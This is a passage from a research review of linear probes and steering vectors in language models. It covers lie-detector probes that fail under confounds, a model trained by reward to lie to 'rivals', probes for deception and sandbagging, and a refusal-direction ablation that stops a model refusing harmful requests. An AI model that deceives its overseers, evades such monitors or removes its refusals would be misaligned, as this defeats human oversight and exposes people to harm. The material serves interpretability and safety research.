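| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
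| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe from the same study | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when the prompt revealed whether the reply was a lie. When the honest and lying replies had the same character prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.90 to 0.33. On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below chance except the last one, which had ranked most ordinary lies the wrong way round.

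These probes are all linear and differ mainly in their training data. The new probe shows the effect of the data especially clearly. Its training set was similar to the one in the second row, with added questions for which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. For example, the prompt says to answer "No" to everything and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, but "Yes" is still labeled true. Adding such questions raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00. It also raised the score in the second condition from 0.89 to 0.98, which is better evidence of a real improvement because the researchers designed the questions to remove the compliance and likelihood confounds.

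The new probe averaged at least 0.90 in both persona conditions in all three models, but it did worse on some fictional characters. In Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.69 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both replies followed the character prompt. There are probably other confounds too. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.17 when both replies followed the character prompt.

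### When two labels are identical

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) isolated the problem in a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit.

| User | Secret bit (truth label) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

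If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are identical in every example, so training on either label gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither more ally data nor held-out ally data can show which property the probe measures.

The labels become opposites when the user is a rival. Take any two rival trials, one with a secret bit of 1 and one with 0. If the probe gives the first a higher score, it ranks the pair correctly for truth and incorrectly for the prescribed answer. If it gives the second a higher score, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half for each. Every pair therefore contributes a total of 1 to the two measures, so

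AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, after which it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 for truth on the same rival trials, which suggests that the model still represented the truth.

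Mixed training removes the ambiguity because the two labels disagree in half of the examples. A probe that follows only the prescribed answer would get every rival example wrong, so training favours a direction that separates true bits in both contexts. Bürger and colleagues' negated statements did the same for the truth direction. The game also randomised which letter stood for 0 and which for 1, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the output letter.

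The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the other probe, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The secret bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may just read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, models had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Mixed probes still reached 1.000 in later layers of some models, but those models didn't lie reliably.

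The formula also doesn't predict which property a particular probe will follow. Two other reward-trained models always gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the ally-trained probes scored 0.82 and 0.97 for truth.

Two probes with perfect validation scores can give opposite results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, he compared two probes trained on conversations with allies, one using that wording and the other using a reference wording. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations with the first wording. On the same trials with rivals, the first probe gave a truth score of 0.080 and the second gave 0.986.

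Across 14 wordings, probes retrained for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the reused reference probe always scored at least 0.875. A researcher who used only the retrained probes could easily mistake their larger spread for a change in what the model represents. Reusing a probe isn't always better, though. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the simple game to the harder version, one probe's score fell to 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

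Instructed-dishonesty data can have the same problem when the model writes its own replies. If it lies in a share d₁ of replies under the honest instruction and d₂ under the dishonest one, and both instructions are equally common, the labels "told to be dishonest" and "lied" agree in a share

½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of examples. If the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% under the dishonest one, the labels agree in 94% of cases. Only the remaining 6% can help a probe to distinguish lying from having been told to lie.

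### Text the model did not write

Many of these probes learn from "off-policy" text, which researchers wrote and presented as the model's reply. A monitor would have to judge "on-policy" text, which the model wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did worse on generated sentences than on its usual test statements. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on supplied text and tested them on the model's own replies, but the kind of deception changed at the same time, so the change in who wrote the text may not be the only reason for the weak average.

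*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also tests whether off-policy text caused the failures. When both replies followed the character prompt, the true reply was off-policy because the model had written it as the default assistant. Placing both replies after the default assistant prompt made the false reply off-policy instead. The Goldowsky-Dill probe then scored 0.82, up from 0.44, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99, up from 0.33. Off-policy text alone therefore can't explain the failures. Likelihood and compliance fit the scores much better, since both favour the true reply after the assistant prompt and the false reply after the character prompt.

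Probes trained off-policy can still do well on a model's own text. The new probe in that study was trained only on supplied replies, yet its average AUROC was at least 0.94 in all three models when each reply followed the prompt that had produced it. On-policy training doesn't guarantee transfer, since Goyal and colleagues trained on the models' own replies and still found a large drop on new kinds of lie. None of these studies trained the same probe on both kinds of text with everything else held fixed, so the size of the effect of off-policy training remains unclear.

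### Restricting what the probe can use

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve transfer by limiting a probe to a few directions that seem less tied to its training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose these directions by comparing a model's activations as it played different characters. For deception, the model answered questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower), and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main axes along which the averages differed. A new probe then used only the three numbers giving an activation's position along these axes, instead of the thousands in the full activation.

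They tested this on five deception datasets and, with a different set of characters, on five sycophancy datasets, where Ying and colleagues' truth probes had also transferred poorly. The new probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. But transfer got worse between some pairs where it had already worked well, and some probes did worse on their own dataset. The study covered only two small models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and six of the ten test sets had 40 examples or fewer, so the individual gains are uncertain.

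Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead looked for useful directions in the training data. They found the 100 main axes of variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on role-playing examples of deception. Another language model read the examples at each end of an axis, described how they differed and rated how well that difference would apply elsewhere. The probe used only the 19 axes that received the highest rating twice.

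| Test data | Ordinary probe | Axes chosen from descriptions | Axes chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports concealing insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column isn't a fair measure of transfer, because choosing the axes required labelled examples from the test dataset. But the probe's weights came entirely from the role-playing data, so those data were enough to find a much better direction than ordinary training produced. The axes with the most weight in an ordinary probe transferred no better than the full activations. Choosing axes from descriptions closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tried only one model and one training dataset.

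## Does the choice of dataset decide which concepts look linear?

The choice of labels and examples can make the same information look linear or nonlinear. Concepts also differ widely in how linear they look. When researchers tested a long list of relations instead of a few popular concepts, fewer than half looked linear. It is harder to show that the standard datasets favour linear concepts, and most of the evidence for that is indirect.

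### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture discs by flipping them. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from game records, without any information about the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes performed poorly. This suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

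*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, which replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". The table gives the range of accuracy across the model's layers.

| Probe | Labels for each square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the square's usual state at that move) | Black, white, empty | 62% |
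| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

Even the 75% accuracy is poor evidence that the probe detected colour. On average over a game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would score about 73%.

Relabelling helps because colour is a combination of two simpler facts. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour, with +1 for black, is then

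c = m × p

If the model stores m and p along separate directions, black discs sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line can separate these two groups, but a nonlinear probe can.

The examples matter here as well as the labels. In a dataset containing only positions with Black to move, p is always 1 and c equals m, so a linear probe for "black" should do as well as one for "mine". A researcher would report that the model represents colour linearly. On White's turns the probe would get the colours backwards, much as truth probes trained on affirmative statements confused true and false on negated ones.

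Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They pushed the activations from "yours" towards "mine" for a chosen square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also found "my piece" labels linearly readable, even in a one-layer version of the model.

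Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, as used in Newton's law of gravity. This representation is linear in squared distance but not in distance. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose an awkward label. But if researchers can keep redefining a concept until a probe works, no failure can count against linearity. An experiment on the model's output, like the one with edited boards, gives some protection against this.

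### Forty-seven relations

The best evidence on how linearity varies between concepts comes from work on relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) collected 47 relations for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*: 26 factual, 8 commonsense (a banana is yellow), 6 linguistic and 7 reflecting biases, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

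For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", they recorded the activation s at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis", in an earlier layer. They also recorded the final activation o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, which we can write as o = F(s). Near a known subject s₀, a linear approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged this approximation over eight subjects to get one map for the whole relation:

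o ≈ βWs + b

The averaged W tends to underestimate changes, and the constant β corrects for this. The researchers then applied the map to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is how often it gave the same next token as the full model.

In 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for most subjects. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answer for more than 6% of subjects, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The model had the information but didn't retrieve it in a way that one linear map could reproduce. They saw this most often when the answers were names of people or companies, and suggest that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer.

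That 48% is far below the 98% success rate in Wehner and colleagues' count of steering experiments on popular concepts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a relation map must pick the right token from the whole vocabulary, while a steering vector need only shift the output in the right direction. Still, the gap resembles the drop in accuracy when word-analogy tests moved to a broader set of relations. The 48% may even be an overestimate, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model already got right, which for GPT-J were 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples.

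### Common facts and rare ones

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why some of these relations are linear and others aren't. They used 24 of the factual relations and counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the models' training text. They could do this at eight points during training for the OLMo models, because the developers publish the training data in order.

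Their main measure was causality. They used the linear map in reverse to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, and counted how often this worked. They preferred causality to faithfulness, which can be high just because a model keeps giving the same answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives the same warning about faithfulness.

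Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached that count early or late in training made little difference in the OLMo models.

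Stars and their constellations were an exception to the usual link between linearity and knowledge. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also used their linearity measures to estimate how often an answer appears in the training data. They trained a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used the model's confidence and accuracy. Linearity therefore carries some information about frequency beyond what confidence and accuracy provide.

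These results suggest one way probing datasets could be biased. Researchers need facts that the model knows and that have reliable labels, so they choose well-known ones, such as which country a large city is in. If models represent frequently mentioned facts more linearly, these datasets will make a model's knowledge look more linear than a representative sample would.

This is an inference, and one reason to doubt it is that a relation map covers the step from a subject to an answer, while a truth probe reads an activation after the model has processed both. A model could work out a company's chief executive nonlinearly and still represent the finished statement as true along the usual truth direction. Researchers could test the inference by writing common and rare facts in the same template, keeping only those the model knows, and comparing linear with nonlinear probes on each group.

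Merullo and colleagues found a correlation in three models but leave open whether common concepts are more linear or just easier to find with current methods. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to take the second possibility seriously. It reports the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with faithfulness of 87.5% for countries and their capitals but 7.5% for people and their fathers.

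They could predict much of this spread without using the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used a similar linear approximation to see which words the subject's activation promoted. Across 28 relations, the eventual answer's rank among these words correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation seems to be linear when the subject's activation already promotes the answer strongly before the prompt mentions the relation. That fits Merullo and colleagues' result, since "France" is likely to promote words that often appear with it.

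But Rohweder and colleagues also found flaws in the relations dataset that could make rare subjects look nonlinear. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the model seems to associate the surname with a law firm. For a star named "rho01 Cnc", the activation promoted words about machining, because CNC is also a type of machine tool. In such cases the linear map may fail because the model has identified the wrong subject.

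Other flaws can make a relation look more linear than it is. The tests check only the first token of an answer. When the model was asked which university each of 91 people attended, 54 of its answers began with "University", so a map that always outputs "University" would agree with the model on all 54. Having few possible answers can also make a relation look more linear. For names and their usual gender, the map was much more faithful than the neutral prompt predicted. Standard probing datasets usually have only two labels, so they may have the same effect.

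### Shapes that two labels can't reveal

A dataset with two labels can reveal a boundary between two groups, but not how a model arranges a concept with many values. Engels and colleagues, cited in a survey by Lee and colleagues, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

Suppose a model places the days evenly around a circle, with day k at

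( cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7) )

where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Whether a linear probe succeeds then depends on how a dataset groups the days.

| Labels in the dataset | Does a linear probe succeed? |
|---|---|
| Weekday or weekend | Yes |
| Monday or Thursday | Yes |
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday, or the other days | No |
| All seven days, with a separate score for each | Yes |

A line can separate any run of neighbouring days on the circle from the rest, but it can't separate alternating days. Real activations have many more dimensions, which might make alternating days separable too. Three of the four datasets would support a claim that the model represents days linearly, and none would show that the days form a circle.

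The circle matters more for steering. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions. A "next day" vector built from Mondays and Tuesdays would push Thursday back towards Wednesday.

Circles count against some versions of the linear representation hypothesis but not others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of different claims. No single direction can capture a circle, but a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so it is compatible with a version that allows multidimensional features.

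Lee and colleagues also list spirals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found one in how three models represent numbers for two-digit addition, and Lei and Cooper found one in how a version of Llama 3 represents the chemical elements. If a spiral rises around a central axis, a dataset that contrasts large numbers with small ones would reveal the axis but not the turns.

For numbers, the direction can also depend on the sentence. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main axes of variation for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variation in another. But linear maps could line up most pairs of tasks, with correlations usually between 0.80 and 0.90, and the numbers kept similar positions relative to one another. With nine numbers and only a few sentences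 per task, some of this agreement could be chance. If it is real, researchers could find one size direction in sentences like "I have a total of 3 apples" and another in sentences like "The number after two is three", and neither would necessarily work on the other set of sentences.

Hu and colleagues also found that the direction for odd and even numbers was at 89 degrees to the direction for size, so the two were almost independent. The direction for prime and composite numbers was at 69 degrees to the direction for size, which the researchers link to composite numbers becoming more common as numbers get larger. A probe for primes trained on the numbers 1 to 9 could therefore rely partly on size.

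### One label, several directions

Rhetorical questions are a useful comparison because few researchers have probed for them. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, which annotators had labelled as rhetorical or as requests for information. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

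The better probes had an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9 on the dataset they were trained on and still about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, although the cosine between the two directions was usually only 0.2 to 0.4. When the probes ranked the same questions by how rhetorical they were, their top fifths often shared less than a third of their questions (a Jaccard index below 0.2), compared with about a fifth expected by chance.

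At one layer of Qwen, the direction derived from Reddit data gave its highest scores to long arguments in which a question introduces the next point. The direction derived from Twitter data ranked short, abrupt questions highest, and its second-ranked passage was one that annotators had labelled as a genuine request for information. The study concludes that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that respond to different cues.

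The rankings are better evidence than the cosines that the choice of dataset matters, because probes with a low cosine can still transfer almost perfectly, as Ying and colleagues found for truth. But the rankings also depend on the probing method. When difference of means and the trained classifiers were fitted to the same dataset, their top fifths overlapped by only about 0.25, so much of the disagreement appears without any change of dataset. One concept outside the usual list was linearly readable and transferred reasonably well, which counts against the idea that only popular concepts work.

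In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested more concepts and many more models, covering ten changes, such as two becoming three or a clean thing becoming dirty, in 46 image models. They tested each change in several settings, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered objects. In each setting, they paired similar images, such as a two and a three, and checked whether the difference between the two representations pointed in a consistent direction across pairs. They then compared this direction with the differences in another setting. The table gives the share of tests in which the agreement was statistically detectable for some of the changes.

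| Change | Within a setting | Between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

A researcher using one setting at a time would have found nearly every concept linear in nearly every model, but the results between settings depend much more on the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that dogs, horses and wrinkles look similar across settings, while three fingers and a handwritten "3" have little in common.

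The 52.2% may be too low, since some concepts had only 30 images for each condition and a weak shared direction could go undetected. But a shared direction can also be detectable and still weak. In one model trained on images with captions, every pair of number settings had a detectable shared direction, but the cosines between digits and fingers were only about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 within each setting. We also can't assume that language models have this problem to the same degree, because text often uses the word "three" for both fingers and apples.

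### Reasons to expect linear structure

There are also theoretical reasons to expect linear representations whatever dataset a researcher uses. A language model computes the probability of each possible next word from its final activation h and a vector u for that word. For two words, such as "king" and "queen",

log( P(king) / P(queen) ) = h · (u_king − u_queen)

Any property that determines the choice between these words must therefore affect h along the direction u_king − u_queen. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues have developed theories of linear representation for this final step. But Lee and colleagues point out that these results apply only to the last layer, while researchers usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. Several known nonlinear examples, including the spiral for addition, come from the last layer.

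*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the argument to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, because attention also uses linear maps to do this. The paper proves that any feature a model reads through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context. However, the theorem assumes that some linear readout already recovers the feature in all of these contexts. It describes the form of such features but doesn't show how many of a model's features are like this.

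They also trained a small model with a nonlinear output layer instead of a linear one, to divide numbers in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe for the answer reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. A linear output layer may therefore encourage linear structure, although this was a small model with an artificial task.

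Their tests on language models covered eight tasks and four models. They compared the activation for a name, such as "France", with activations for descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions, the name was closer to descriptions of the same thing than to descriptions of other things in 86% to 98% of the attention components in Llama 3 8B. These concepts are more varied than truth and sentiment, but countries and cartoon characters are also common in training text, so the results don't show whether the same holds for rare concepts.

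Lee and colleagues' examples are also varied. In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation, plurals and capitals, though not for the relation between a part and a whole. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge with a sparse autoencoder, a method that finds recurring directions without labelled examples. The choice of labels can't explain that result. But sparse autoencoders can find only directions, so they can't show how much of the model is organised in another way.

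### How strong is the case for selection bias?

Selection bias would arise if the concepts researchers choose to test were more linear than the ones they leave out. The evidence that concepts differ in how linear they are is strong. Hernandez and colleagues reported results for all 47 of their relations, including the failures, and Merullo and colleagues found similar differences in other models. The Othello result also leaves little doubt that changing the labels can reverse a conclusion about linearity, although it comes from one small model.

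Evidence from frequency suggests that popular concepts are relatively linear, but only if two assumptions hold. The first is that standard datasets contain unusually common facts. This is probably true, but none of these studies compared the frequency of those facts with that of a model's other knowledge. The second is that the correlation between frequency and linearity found in relation maps extends to other concepts. It may not extend to probes for truth, and it has even less bearing on sentiment or deception, which aren't relations between a subject and an answer.

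Researchers also select their counterexamples. Days and months are obvious places to look for circles, and few other concepts repeat in such a regular cycle. The published exceptions are no more representative of concepts in general than the published successes. These exceptions are enough to reject a general claim of linearity based on the standard datasets, but they don't show how many concepts are linear.

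A direct test would draw concepts at random from a large list, such as a dictionary, build every dataset the same way and report every result. It would need nonlinear probes as well as linear ones, because if neither kind can detect a concept, the model may not have learned it.

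## How often do results hold on new datasets and domains?

Probing results often hold on new data, but they are usually weaker. In a test of 94 targets, probes that were nearly perfect on their own datasets averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on a new source. Steering vectors are less dependable. On several datasets, the same vector pushes the model the wrong way for almost half the inputs. These figures depend heavily on what each study counts as success.

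### A test built from 337 datasets

For *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) drew their concepts from 13,427 papers about benchmarks (standard tests of what language models can do) instead of choosing popular ones. They noted what each paper set out to measure and grouped the answers into 182 categories. They kept 94 that plain text could cover, such as causal reasoning, toxicity and code translation, and call these targets. For these they gathered 44,387 texts from 337 public datasets. Every target has at least two independent datasets, and the median is three.

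They chose the targets without looking at probe scores, which removes one source of selection bias. But they used models' activations to flag doubtful pairings of a dataset with a target, and after a manual review they removed 25 of the 378 original pairings. This may have raised the scores slightly, although the reviewers judged each pairing by its content.

For each target, Li and colleagues held out one dataset, found a direction using the others, and checked whether it ranked the held-out texts above texts from other targets. They repeated this for each of the target's datasets and took the median AUROC. Across 94 targets and 12 models, these medians averaged 0.814 for difference of means and 0.808 for logistic regression. Difference of means had the slightly higher average, but logistic regression more often had the best score of the four methods tested (46% of cases, against 26%), so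 neither was clearly better.

They also split each target's texts at random, so the same datasets supplied both training and test examples. The AUROC was then almost always close to 1, because a probe could tell the datasets apart. A researcher who ran only this test would have reported success for nearly every target.

The average of 0.814 is probably a little high. For each method, Li and colleagues compared the scores from the tested layers and reported the layer with the best average. Their breakdown by layer also gives figures about 0.03 lower for two of the models at the best layer.

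With difference of means, 56 of the 94 targets had an average AUROC of at least 0.80, and 13 were below 0.60. The average was at chance for reasoning about graphs (0.49), robustness to changes in the prompt (0.50) and working out abstract rules (0.51).

### Concepts or kinds of benchmark?

This test labels each text by the benchmark it came from, not by what the text expresses. One text labeled "normative ethical alignment" describes someone paying for an expensive hotel with a credit card they found. A text about returning the card would get the same label if it came from the same dataset. The target's score of 0.82 therefore shows that ethics questions can be told apart from other benchmark questions, but not that the model separates right from wrong.

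Some of the sample texts have little to do with their targets. "Uncertainty metacognition" scored 0.89, but its sample is a simple arithmetic problem about buying a pen and paper. "Social pragmatic alignment" scored 0.91, but its sample record contains a pointer to another file instead of readable text. The same question about Rosalind Franklin is the sample for both "formal deductive reasoning", which scored 0.57, and "multi step reasoning trace management", which scored 0.76.

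The highest scores also tend to go to texts that are easy to recognise by their form. The nine coding targets average 0.92 and the six multilingual ones 0.91, compared with 0.76 for reasoning and 0.77 for social skills. We can estimate how far form alone would get a probe. Suppose that every text for a coding target looks like code, and that a share q of the negative texts does too. A classifier that recognises code and nothing else would have

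AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

because it ranks code above other text and ties when both texts are code. Coding targets account for 42 of the 358 pairings of datasets and targets, or about 12%. With q at 0.12, the AUROC is 0.94, slightly above the coding targets' actual average. The probes may well detect something more specific than code, but these scores don't require it.

A text-only baseline also did well in a separate matching test. Li and colleagues split each target's datasets into two halves, averaged the activations in each half, and tried to match the halves from the same target. With 94 targets to choose from, matching by activations was correct 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a baseline using only counts of words and word pairs and 1.0% for random groupings. The baseline therefore achieved about 83% of the activations' improvement over random groupings. It doesn't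 apply directly to the average of 0.814, which comes from a different test.

For summarisation, the texts from all three datasets ended with the same instruction to summarise faithfully and concisely, and the AUROC was 1.00. When the instruction was reworded differently for each dataset, the AUROC stayed above 0.99. The high score therefore didn't depend on the exact wording, but every text still ended by asking for a summary, which is easy to detect.

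The targets are therefore closer to kinds of benchmark than to concepts such as truth or sentiment. *RepBench* is still a useful test of whether a probe works on data from a new source, and one of its clearer results is that using several sources helps. For the 16 targets with enough datasets, Li and colleagues repeated the matching test, in which guessing would succeed 6% of the time, with one, two or three datasets on each side.

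| Datasets on each side | Correct matches among 16 targets |
|---|---|
| One | 20.6% |
| Two | 29.0% |
| Three | 33.9% |

All 12 models improved at each step. Averaging over sources seems to cancel some source-specific effects, as it did for truth probes trained on many datasets. Even with three sources on each side, about two thirds of the matches were wrong.

### Replacing the data in two steering experiments

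Li and colleagues also repeated two published steering experiments with different training data. They kept the model, the method and the final test the same, so any change in the result must come from the data.

The original refusal experiment found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing or subtracting this direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Li and colleagues found a new direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using 256 prompts from seven benchmarks. JailbreakBench and HarmBench, in the table below, are collections of harmful requests.

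| Test | No steering | Original data | *RepBench* data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, direction removed: not refused | 4% | 100% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench, direction subtracted: not refused | 4% | 99% | 91% |
| HarmBench, direction removed: not refused | 5% | 100% | 82% |
| HarmBench, direction subtracted: not refused | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Alpaca, direction added: refused | 0% | 100% | 87% |

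On average, the new direction kept 86% of the original effect. Like the original, it separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when used as a probe. However, the researchers identified refusals by looking for set phrases, so a garbled reply would count as not refusing.

The truthfulness experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and 1,000 contrast pairs. Li and colleagues replaced the original pairs with examples from HaluEval, a dataset of made-up and accurate answers, and tested the new vector on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Switching from subtracting the original vector to adding it changed the average probability of a wrong answer by 13.4 percentage points. Making the same switch with the new vector changed it by 10.5 points, 78% as much.

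This is good evidence that neither effect depends on a single dataset. But refusal and truthfulness are among the concepts researchers have steered most successfully, so we shouldn't expect the same result for all 94 targets. The new refusal data could also share confounds with the old, such as topic.

### Many datasets, for other purposes

Several other broad studies used many datasets to compare methods, which is a different question from how often findings hold.

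In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders, whose directions researchers can often describe in words, lead to better probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, with and without sparse autoencoder probes among the options. Sparse autoencoder probes did best on validation data for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average test score.

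They also changed the test examples for eight tasks. They switched the language in three tasks, and in three others they altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, harder versions of tests for grammar and inference. Ordinary logistic regression was generally more robust to these changes than sparse autoencoder probes were.

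A probe built from interpretable features can still rely on irrelevant ones. Researchers trained one such probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested it in another language. Of its eight features, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room feature raised the AUROC on the new language by 0.024.

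An earlier paper, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), studied 69 changes between training and test data. It used reward models, which are classifiers that judge which of two replies better follows an instruction. After training on Python programming, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

Clymer and colleagues found that the models tended to prefer replies that were more probable as text. This can look like an understanding of what makes a good reply, because good replies are often the more probable ones in ordinary data. The models often failed on prompts designed to separate quality from probability, such as those offering the model money for a wrong answer. On the 15 hardest changes, several methods that read the model's internal representations beat ordinary fine-tuning, but on six of them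 these methods were still close to chance or worse.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covered far more concepts, with 500 in each of eight tasks. The tasks tested detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o mini wrote replies that included each concept, and 144 examples were enough to train a probe. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every activation-editing method it tested.

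The steering score combines three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for whether the reply includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero. For example, a vector that inserts the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence scores zero if the reply ignores the question.

A probe trained on these data could learn to recognise the writer, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones. The test set partly guards against this with harder negatives, also written by GPT-4o mini, which use a related word in another sense. The concepts aren't a random sample, because they came from descriptions of directions that sparse autoencoders had already found in these models. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of how many concepts in general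 are linear.

### Steering vectors that work backwards

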